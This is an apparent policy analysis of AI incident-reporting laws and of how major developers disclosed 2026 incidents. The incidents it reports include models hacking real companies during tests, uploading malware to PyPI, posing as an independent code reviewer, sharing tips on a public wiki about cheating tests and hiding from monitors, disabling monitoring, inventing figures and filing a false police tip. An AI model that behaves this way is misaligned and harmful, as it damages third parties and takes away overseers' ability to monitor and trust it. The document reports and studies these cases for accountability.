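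All three laws apply to *frontier developers*, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must report any *critical safety incident*. The full text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's parameters without permission, and this results in death or injury.
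2. Harm results because a catastrophic risk has materialised.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

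These conditions are so demanding that none of the three laws would clearly require Anthropic to report the theft of its most capable model's parameters if the thief had not yet hurt anyone with them. A warning would be most useful at that stage, before any harm is done.

The laws require every frontier developer to report, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to do so.

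### Europe and China

The EU AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, which broadly means the most capable ones. Under Article 55, their developers must report *serious incidents* to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
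- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

No minimum number of victims applies, so a single death is enough.

The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the law, sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". Signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. Meta, which declined to sign when the Code came out in July 2025, must still report serious incidents but isn't bound by those deadlines.

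China's Interim Measures for generative AI services require companies that offer these services to the public in mainland China to report illegal content and illegal use. When a company finds illegal content, it must promptly stop the model from producing it, correct the model through training or other means, and tell the authorities. If it finds a customer using the service for illegal activities, it must warn or restrict the customer, keep records and report the case. These duties apply even if no harm has occurred, and the Measures set no deadline in days.

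| Law | What developers must report | Deadline and recipient | Maximum penalty | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, to the Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | No individual reports; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No individual reports; anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
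| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | The same | 72 hours, to the state emergency agency and the attorney general | The same as in New York | No individual reports; anonymised yearly summary from 2029 |
| EU AI Act, since August 2025 | Serious incidents | Without undue delay, to the AI Office; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No routine publication |
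| China's Interim Measures, since August 2023 | Illegal content and illegal use | Promptly, to the relevant authorities | Suspension of the service, plus penalties under other laws | No routine publication |

The three state laws also require developers to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

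The American fines are small for companies of this size. A first penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's revenue, whereas the European maximum is at least 3%.

### Three events under five laws

Suppose a researcher reports a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, and nobody has used it to do harm. None of the state laws requires the developer to report this, because no one has died or been injured and no catastrophic risk has materialised. Deception is covered only when a model deceives its developer, and here the user deceived the model. It is not a serious incident in the EU either, though signatories of the Code must update their safety report to the AI Office if they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds. A universal jailbreak could well undermine that case. Only China's rules would clearly require a report,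 assuming the instructions count as illegal content.

In June 2026, Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 led the US government to restrict the model within days. SB 53 and the EU's rules were both in force, but neither would have required Anthropic to report the jailbreak.

SB 53 would almost certainly not have applied to the extortion case that Anthropic published in August 2025, even if the law had been in force. A customer used a model to extort money from at least 17 organisations, with demands of up to $500,000. If 17 victims had each paid that much, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of California's threshold. A person also directed the attacks, so the model did not act without meaningful human oversight.

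SB 53's focus on catastrophes suggests that the harm itself must reach the threshold, but the wording is ambiguous. The law covers harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and a risk can materialise on a smaller scale than feared. A regulator could argue that a $10 million attack by an unsupervised model counts if it could have caused $1 billion in damage.

In the EU, extortion on this scale would probably count as serious harm to property, which signatories must report within 15 days. The five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches might apply instead, but it is less clear whether that category includes every attack a customer carries out on other companies using the model. The EU's duty to report began on August 2, 2025, so whether it covered the real case depends on when Anthropic learned of the attacks. In China, a provider would have to report the customer.

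The law is hardest to apply when a model breaks into another company during a test, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026. Nobody died and the damage was far less than $1 billion, so only SB 53's category about deception could apply. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and METR found that some of them had created false records. But breaking out of an isolated environment is not obviously deception. The exception for tests probably doesn't help OpenAI, because the company designed the test to bring out hacking, not deception of its staff. California would also have to show that the behaviour demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, and hundreds of agents attacking a company without being told to is fairly strong evidence of that.

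If the incident did qualify, the deadline would depend on when OpenAI "discovered" it. If that was July 20, when the company connected its agents to the attack, the report was due by August 4. If it was July 5, when the company found that agents had taken over an internal service, the report was due by July 20. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour period starts when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to delay reporting by continuing to investigate. If those states' laws had been in force, a report would have been due by July 23 at the latest.

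The EU's rules were in force, but the Commission could not impose fines until August 2. It is unclear how the rules apply to an experimental model that OpenAI never put on the market, although GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use, also took part.

| | Jailbreak with no known harm | Extortion by a customer | Break-in during a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | Almost certainly not | Perhaps, within 15 days |
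| New York and Illinois | No | Almost certainly not | Perhaps, within 72 hours |
| EU, for signatories of the Code | No, but the safety report may need an update | Probably, within 5 or 15 days | Probably, within 5 days, if the rules cover the model |
| China | Yes, if the content is illegal | Yes | Probably not, if the model is not offered to the public |

A later discovery at OpenAI may fit SB 53's wording better. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the company disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Since this happened in internal use, the exception for tests would probably not apply. The company would still have had to decide whether the agents had used deception and whether their behaviour showed a higher catastrophic risk.

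### Investigations and lawsuits in 2026

Much of the legal pressure on developers in 2026 came from older laws. In October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that Anthropic had said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

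The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so its investigation may show whether a company's public statements about safety are enforceable promises. But a company that promises nothing is hard to accuse of deception. SB 53 partly solves this problem by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and fining them if they don't follow it. Developers have 30 days to publish and justify any material change to the framework. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

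California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The state alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). It wants the court to make OpenAI monitor its models and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). It also wants OpenAI to be made to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

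The state is also asking for $2,500 per violation. Bonta described the attack as one of "80 known incidents" (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). If a court counted each incident as one violation, the total would be $200,000 for each defendant. The total could be far larger if the court counted every misleading statement or every misled customer.

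According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK points out that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's office says the full extent of the problem is still unknown because OpenAI has not answered its "detailed questions" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

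OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He described OpenAI's response as "extensive and transparent" and pointed to its technical report, the independent review and its stronger safeguards. He also said the company would keep sharing information with the attorney general.

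The suit could fill the gaps in OpenAI's account of its leaders' decisions, because a court can force a company to hand over documents and make its managers testify. The public may still learn little if the parties settle.

The suit could also make other developers more guarded. The complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure about disabled monitoring, as well as research in which the company found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Lawyers at other companies will notice that prosecutors used both as evidence. Courts and regulators could reduce this effect by lowering penalties for developers that disclose promptly and fully.

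British Columbia has sued OpenAI, alleging that it failed to warn the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker's violent messages. SB 53 was in force during the shootings in February 2026, but not when OpenAI banned her account in June 2025. The law would not have required a warning anyway, because its 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and one user who may be planning a shooting is not one. The lawsuit may help establish whether a developer has a duty to warn when no AI law requires it.

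### The liability bill

In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which would have protected developers from liability for *critical harms*. The bill defines these as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or through criminal conduct by a model acting on its own.

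To qualify for the protection, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol and follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its test results. It would have lost the protection only if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, so it would not have been liable to victims for harm caused by negligence alone.

Anthropic opposed the bill from the start. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote an Anthropic spokesperson calling the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". OpenAI withdrew its support after a public backlash.

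A bill like SB 3444 could in theory encourage openness, since fear of liability is one reason developers stay silent. But its disclosure provisions applied only before a launch, and it did not require developers to report incidents afterwards. It might also have discouraged companies from reading reports of jailbreaks, because a company that ignores a dangerous flaw it knows about looks reckless, while one that never read the report may look only negligent.

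SB 315, the law that Illinois enacted, contains no such protection. The final text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, preserves victims' existing legal rights but does not let them sue over breaches of the act itself.

### Employees who report dangers

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. These employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give employees who use it monthly updates. They must share the reports every quarter with the company's officers and directors, but not with anyone the employee has accused.

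An employee who sues over retaliation only has to show that their report probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. If the employee wins, the court can make the company pay the employee's legal fees.

The main weakness is that these rules cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If someone on call at OpenAI on June 27 had that job and believed the hacking test should stop, SB 53 would have protected them for telling the attorney general, but not for warning Hugging Face or a newspaper. An engineer who trained the models and saw the same alert would have had to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Even if SB 53 had been in force at the time, its rules would not have helped the OpenAI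 employees who debated calling the police about the Tumbler Ridge account, because one person with a gun does not fit the law's definition of a catastrophic risk.

Illinois's SB 315 has similar whistleblower protections but omits California's rules on proof and legal fees. New York's *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) has no section on whistleblowers, so employees must rely on the state's general labour law.

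### Could confidential reports replace public ones?

All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California's legislature reasoned that the reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold attack methods and unfixed flaws, and companies may be more open with an agency if rivals and journalists cannot read their reports.

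But the agencies may not learn much. A report to California needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer need not explain the causes, list the warnings it missed or say what will change. It could comply with a few sentences, whereas OpenAI's public report on the Hugging Face attack was 37 pages long.

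The reports also reach few of the people who could act on them. California may pass them to lawmakers, the governor, federal authorities and other state agencies, but it has no duty to tell victims or other developers. The yearly summaries will come too late to help anyone protect themselves. Officials may also keep the summaries vague, because there are so few frontier developers that a detailed summary might reveal which company it describes.

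Illinois will give the public somewhat more information. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow the law's rules on safety frameworks. They must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The report should show whether a company has a working process for handling incidents, but it doesn't have to explain any particular incident.

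Confidential reports give governments a useful early warning, but they cannot replace warnings to victims or public postmortems. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose telling governments about jailbreaks first and the public later, and this order would suit other incidents too. A developer could report confidentially within 72 hours, then publish the causes and remedies after the danger had passed, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. New York could try this without another law, because the RAISE Act lets its new office consider further reporting or publication requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident.

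## How developers compare

Outside China, reporting laws let developers decide much of what they tell the public. Developers used that discretion differently after an accident in 2026, when models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each broke into real organisations' systems while the contractor Irregular was testing the models' hacking ability. All four developers knew by about the end of July, but the public did not hear of the last case until mid-September.

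### One contractor, four developers

In a *capture-the-flag* test, the tester hides a piece of information on a practice system and asks the model to break in and find it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the shared problem to one scenario, in which a model helps a dishonest employee get into a company's database. Irregular's engineers had made up a company name that turned out to match a real domain, and some models attacked the real website. According to Irregular, incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, which made them hard to spot among so much other hacking.

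| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins | From April 2026, plus one in January that it found later | No date given | No date given | May 2026 |
| Developer learned | July 23–24 | July 29 | Late July | Late July |
| Victims told | July 27 | By August 4 | No date given | No date given |
| Public told | July 30 | August 4 | August 5 | September 18 |
| What came first | Its own search, after OpenAI's Hugging Face disclosure | A notice from Irregular, then Anthropic's report | An article in The Information | An inquiry from The Wall Street Journal |
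| First public account | Long report | Several paragraphs | Short statement | Short statement |

OpenAI's admission on July 21 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face led Anthropic to check its own records. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began searching 141,006 test runs on Thursday, July 23, and stopped all its hacking tests that day. By the next day it had identified three incidents. The following Monday it notified Irregular and began contacting the three victims. It had reached two of them when it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

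Irregular told OpenAI about its case on July 29. Six days later, OpenAI (2026) reported that a model had exploited a basic weakness in a real website, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data. OpenAI did not say when the break-in happened or which model was responsible.

Meta's announcement came a day after OpenAI's, as The Information was reporting the story. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* quotes Meta as saying a model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. The Information had identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it altered the victim's internal systems. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta promised a "full retrospective" once it had all the facts.

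Google waited about seven weeks to disclose its incidents. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems, guessing a password in one case and using credentials it had found in public repositories in the other two. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said that the model had stopped each time and that Google had made sure the three companies knew. Google also notified the authorities.

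Anthropic and OpenAI each published within six days of learning of their cases, but staying silent would have been harder for OpenAI and Meta than for Anthropic. Anthropic had named the contractor Irregular on July 30, which gave journalists an obvious reason to question Irregular's other customers. Irregular let each customer make its own announcement and waited until afterward to publish its own account. That is normal for a contractor, but it meant that the company best placed to see the whole problem was among the last to describe it.

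### How far the cases differ

Irregular says that all the disclosures concern a single issue and are not materially separate incidents. That fairly describes the attacks on the website with the unlucky name. Irregular says that several developers' models targeted the site and that most leading models could easily have exploited it because it lacked common security practices. But Anthropic says that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario, and the models did very different things once they were online.

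Claude Opus 4.7 caused the worst effects on a victim that Anthropic identified in July. In four runs it attacked the real company that shared the fictional company's name, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In each run it eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install Python code. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. Mythos 5 then used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. A third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

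Gemini's behaviour sounds restrained by comparison. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) adds that it reportedly took no information from the systems it entered. But that impression rests on Google's description of three cases, whereas Anthropic published a long narrative of each of its incidents and later released the full record of the PyPI incident. Anthropic also warned against drawing conclusions about its own models from three uncontrolled cases, and the same caution applies to comparisons between companies.

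None of these models had to break out of a sealed environment, whereas OpenAI's agents did so before they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's August 4 post also covers a separate case at AISI, which had given models internet access so that they could download tools. Across 122 attempts at two challenges, AISI found 19 instances of models taking unsanctioned action on the live internet. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest involved another developer's models, and Willison (2026), in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, identifies Mythos 5 as the main one. In the most serious instance, Mythos 5 tried to get a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer.

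AISI noticed the activity on July 28, three days after the test began, and contained it within about an hour. It told OpenAI on August 3 and published its own incident report at about the same time as OpenAI's post. AISI had made the decision that allowed the attacks, so in its report it was admitting its own part as well as warning others. As a public body, it also did not have to wait for customers to make their own announcements.

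### Google's reason for staying silent

Google said the break-ins did not warrant public disclosure because Gemini had not harmed the companies and had ended each intrusion as soon as it determined the target was real. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) gives another version of this argument, that Google's safety checks had worked as intended.

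This has some merit. The people who could act on the three intrusions, the victims and the authorities, knew about them. Anthropic published the cause before Irregular told Google or within a few days afterwards, so other developers already knew to check their test environments. A report from Google in August would have added much less than Anthropic's did in July.

But "no harm" is a poor test for whether to report. A model that enters the wrong system has still failed even if it then stops, just as an intruder who guesses a company's password, looks around and leaves has still broken in. Under the definitions that security researchers use, a policy violation is enough to make an event an incident. Even if these were only near misses, near misses are worth reporting because the same fault may cause damage next time. Pilots, for example, report mistakes to NASA even when they don't lead to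 a crash.

Google's report would have shown that the problem extended to a fourth developer's models, and therefore probably did not come from one company's training methods. It would also have given researchers three examples of a model stopping, which is the behaviour they want to understand. In early August, when the White House was discussing its testing framework with these same companies, outsiders would have known of cases at only three of the four developers.

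The larger problem is that only Google assessed what its model had done and why. Adkins said Gemini had believed that the websites were part of its test. Anthropic had made much the same claim about Claude in July, but withdrew it nine days before Google confirmed its own case.

A short note from Google in August, without the victims' names, would have attracted a little bad publicity, but less than a newspaper's discovery that the company had kept quiet for seven weeks.

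### Anthropic changes its explanation

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning that the test's set-up was more at fault than the model's tendencies. Claude had attacked real systems because it mistook them for simulated ones. By the end of August, Anthropic was also blaming the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

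On September 9, Anthropic explained the change, saying it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. For the new analysis, researchers changed the evidence Mythos 5 had seen and re-ran it from various points in the original record. When the evidence made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same evidence piece by piece were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

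The new analysis also weakened one of the most reassuring points in the July report, that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself. When researchers re-ran that model, it continued the attack in most runs, so the first result may have been luck. This is a good reason to be careful with Google's account of Gemini, which rests on three runs.

Anthropic then tested newer models in a simulated version of the PyPI case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet. Anthropic also found that monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5's insistence that everything was simulated convinced them too.

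The September report disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's July search had missed it. The company found it in August while gathering records for a review by METR, and then widened the search to about 481 million records. Software flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked, which was not in the July report.

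Publishing quickly and correcting later helped the victims because they heard within days. But it also meant that Anthropic's public explanation was too favorable to its own models for six weeks. Anthropic could have avoided this by describing in July what the models did and leaving open why they did it.

METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader than the one it had with OpenAI. It runs for eight weeks, compared with six days on site at OpenAI, and the two sides can extend it. METR can read records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with its investigators.

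Anthropic has also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to confirm before each test that the environment is sealed, check that the task is solvable, and have a monitor that can end a run. It also asked them to give limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as statements of fact, which may be wrong. Anthropic admitted that its earlier security work had overlooked tests, especially those by outside contractors.

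### Visa forms and a false murder tip

A month later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts a set of less serious cases into four types: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting real forms, getting at data that required a token or a fee, and evading limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It withheld the organisations' names, partly because they asked it to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

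Some of the names became public anyway. Willison quotes a New York Times report that Claude submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website. All were incomplete, and the department did not process them.

The Philadelphia police identified themselves as the department that received a tip from Claude Haiku 4.5. On the night of July 18, the model was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a police page about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a tip claiming to remember someone who matched "the description" near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page did not describe any suspect. Claude's instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

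The police system marked the tip as spam, so no detective saw it. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, told the police on October 7 and met them the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Most of that delay was in detection, since Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to report it. Nine days is slow for a message to a police department, especially as Anthropic had begun contacting the victims of its July incidents within three days of identifying them. But a faster reporting rule would have saved only about a week. To save the other ten weeks, Anthropic would have had to review what its models were doing on live websites much sooner.

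Anthropic described the real-world impact of all these cases as minimal. That seems right about what happened, but in Philadelphia the police's spam filter prevented anything worse. If the tip had got through, detectives might have spent time looking for a person who did not exist, or questioned a real person. By Google's standard, Anthropic would not have needed to publish the case. The police clearly thought they should have heard about it sooner.

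Officials used harsher language than the company. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, quotes the Super Intelligence Force, a new government unit that oversees AI, as referring to "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government systems. The same day, the administration announced that it was now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, linked the requirement directly to Anthropic's disclosure. Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal tests.

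### What outsiders found at OpenAI

OpenAI had started the summer's run of admissions in July, but several of its other cases became public because outsiders found them.

The first concerned DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki about programming that anyone could edit. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) summarises an investigation by the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers. Over about two months, AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to the wiki, using its pages to exchange tips on cheating in tests, hacking and hiding their activity from human monitors. Roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent pointed the others to a backup page.

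The researchers also noticed that the activity stopped abruptly after people linked to OpenAI visited the site. They inferred that OpenAI's staff had found out and shut the agents down. Reuters, which broke the story, quoted unnamed employees who said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but did not say when it had learned about the wiki.

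OpenAI said in its defence that this was a case of *misalignment*, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, and that it resembled cases the company had already disclosed. In a statement quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community has "a clear standard" for reporting misalignment that doesn't look like a traditional security incident.

OpenAI could have emailed the wiki's moderators even without a standard. Editing an open wiki is much milder than breaking into a company, but the moderators were spending their time deleting pages without being able to tell who was behind them. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had also asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer.

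Regulators may have known more than the public. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. If the report arrived before the press coverage, OpenAI may have met its legal duty in Europe while telling nobody else.

About a week later, three of the researchers reported that in May OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own records. In October it confirmed that OpenAI's agents had edited its wikis, tried unsuccessfully to exploit a note-taking tool and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to its database. The edits to Wikipedia's practice pages seem to have begun on May 12, one day after the first test edits on the German wiki. Willison guesses that the same group of agents, or a similar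 one, did much of this.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer has since said the company added monitoring that lets staff stop training immediately if its models reach the internet in ways they should not. He said the change dates from another breach, which involved Medicare.

On the evidence so far, OpenAI was more secretive than Anthropic in these cases, but part of the difference is luck. OpenAI's agents left thousands of public messages under names like "OpenAIResearcher". No outsider noticed Claude's break-in of January 2026, so Anthropic had the chance to announce it first.

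### OpenAI's new timetable

On September 16, nine days after the report on the wiki, OpenAI adopted its own standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of previously undisclosed misbehaviour. In one, a model used other people's access keys without permission to look for earnings figures, then invented the figures when it still could not find them. In another, agents that were supposed to use only local files put them on a public website to share them with one another.

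OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc" and that it had often waited until it could combine several cases in one report, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Some of the newly reported incidents were already old, including one from October 2025 in which a model uploaded a file to the internet so it could cite the file as a source, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

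Under the framework, any employee can flag a case. The safety and alignment teams then decide whether to publish it and assign it to one of three tracks, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes:

| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready to disclose | 6 business days |
| Needs minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Needs larger investigation, which may include notifying outsiders | None |

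The first two targets are tighter than any the other developers have announced. The third track is weaker because it has no deadline, and cases that require OpenAI to notify somebody outside the company, such as incidents that affected other people, are likely to end up there. The German wiki and RubyGems incidents would probably both have been in this track. OpenAI could fix this by setting a separate deadline for telling the people affected, which could fall before the investigation finishes.

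The framework is also voluntary, and the company decides what counts. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events and that legislators should expand them. OpenAI had asked Congress that month to require prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Researchers then said OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites the company had not disclosed.

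Anthropic has promised a regular process as well, with criteria for what it reports and when. Its October report was the first result.

### Ranking companies by what they publish

Several organisations score AI companies so that readers don't have to compare dozens of documents. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, asks a panel of experts to give companies letter grades for safety. Academic researchers run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives companies points for disclosing particular kinds of information. Both depend heavily on what companies publish or choose to tell the assessors.

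Scores like these are a good way to detect a missing document. In March 2025 Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report that usually accompanies a new model. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish such reports for its major models. Anyone could see that the report was missing, so a company that omits one should lose points.

An incident missing from the public record is much harder to catch. On September 17, 2026, the day before Google confirmed its three break-ins, an assessor working from public documents would have found no sign of them, and Google would have looked better than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI's public record was similarly incomplete before the researchers found the German wiki. Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments had a similar limit.

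Counting incidents would make the comparison worse. Anthropic has disclosed four from Irregular's tests, Google three, and OpenAI and Meta one each. Ranking developers by these counts would put Anthropic last, although it searched far more records than any of the others is known to have searched. Giving credit for each disclosure would instead favor the company with the most failures, because it would have the most to disclose.

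A better index could record the share of known incidents that a company announced before outsiders did, the number of days between discovery and the first message to a victim, and the number of test runs the company had searched. Anthropic would do well on the first and third measures. On the second, its results would range from three days in July to nine in Philadelphia. OpenAI would score well for Hugging Face, which it told on the day it made the connection, and badly for the wiki. These figures would still omit undiscovered incidents, but a company could not improve them by looking less carefully.

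### Developers with a thinner public record

SpaceXAI has published less about its failures than the four developers above. Journalists and researchers have supplied much of what the public knows, including the gaps in its restrictions on Grok and the unanswered jailbreak report. But SpaceXAI does allow some outside scrutiny. In May, it and other companies agreed to let the US government test models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements. The Commerce Department's announcement of the new agreements later disappeared from its website, so the public can also have trouble learning how companies cooperate with officials.

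No published account of Irregular's tests names SpaceXAI, but that does not rule out an attack by its models during a test, because a developer can miss one. Anthropic did not discover its own January incident until August, and only because it was preparing files for an outside investigator.

Among the Chinese developers, Moonshot AI, which makes the open-weight Kimi models, has disclosed at least one case. The Indian Express lists the company with Anthropic and Meta as having reported misalignment months after the event.

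For DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, and Mistral in France, a lack of public reports could mean several different things:

- **Nothing happened.** The company's models may not have attacked anyone, perhaps because it runs fewer hacking tests.
- **Nobody looked.** The company may have records of an incident that it has never searched.
- **The company could not see it.** The developer of an open-weight model has no record of what people do with private copies. This excuse does not extend to the company's own tests or to the services it hosts itself.
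- **The authorities know.** The company may have made a confidential report under Chinese or European law.
- **The company kept it quiet.** Google did so for seven weeks, and it faces far more attention from English-speaking journalists than DeepSeek or Alibaba does.

A developer that publishes the results of a search provides useful evidence even if it found nothing, while one that says nothing provides none. Anthropic, for example, said it reviewed 481 million records and found no other incident as serious. The Next Web doubts that many developers have the resources for a search on that scale. Most will have far fewer test runs to check, however, and Anthropic's first search covered only 141,006 runs.

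Governments could ask for such searches as part of their own testing, but that testing may not include open-weight models. Reuters reported in August that the Trump administration had told developers its planned voluntary testing would not cover open-weight models. Meta's Llama models would therefore be exempt.

### The main developers side by side

A company can be open about one kind of problem and guarded about another. Google kept its break-ins quiet, but in January 2025 it published a report on how state-backed hackers were using Gemini, as Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic published its first such report two months later. OpenAI quickly admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but it said nothing about the German wiki until reporters had the story.

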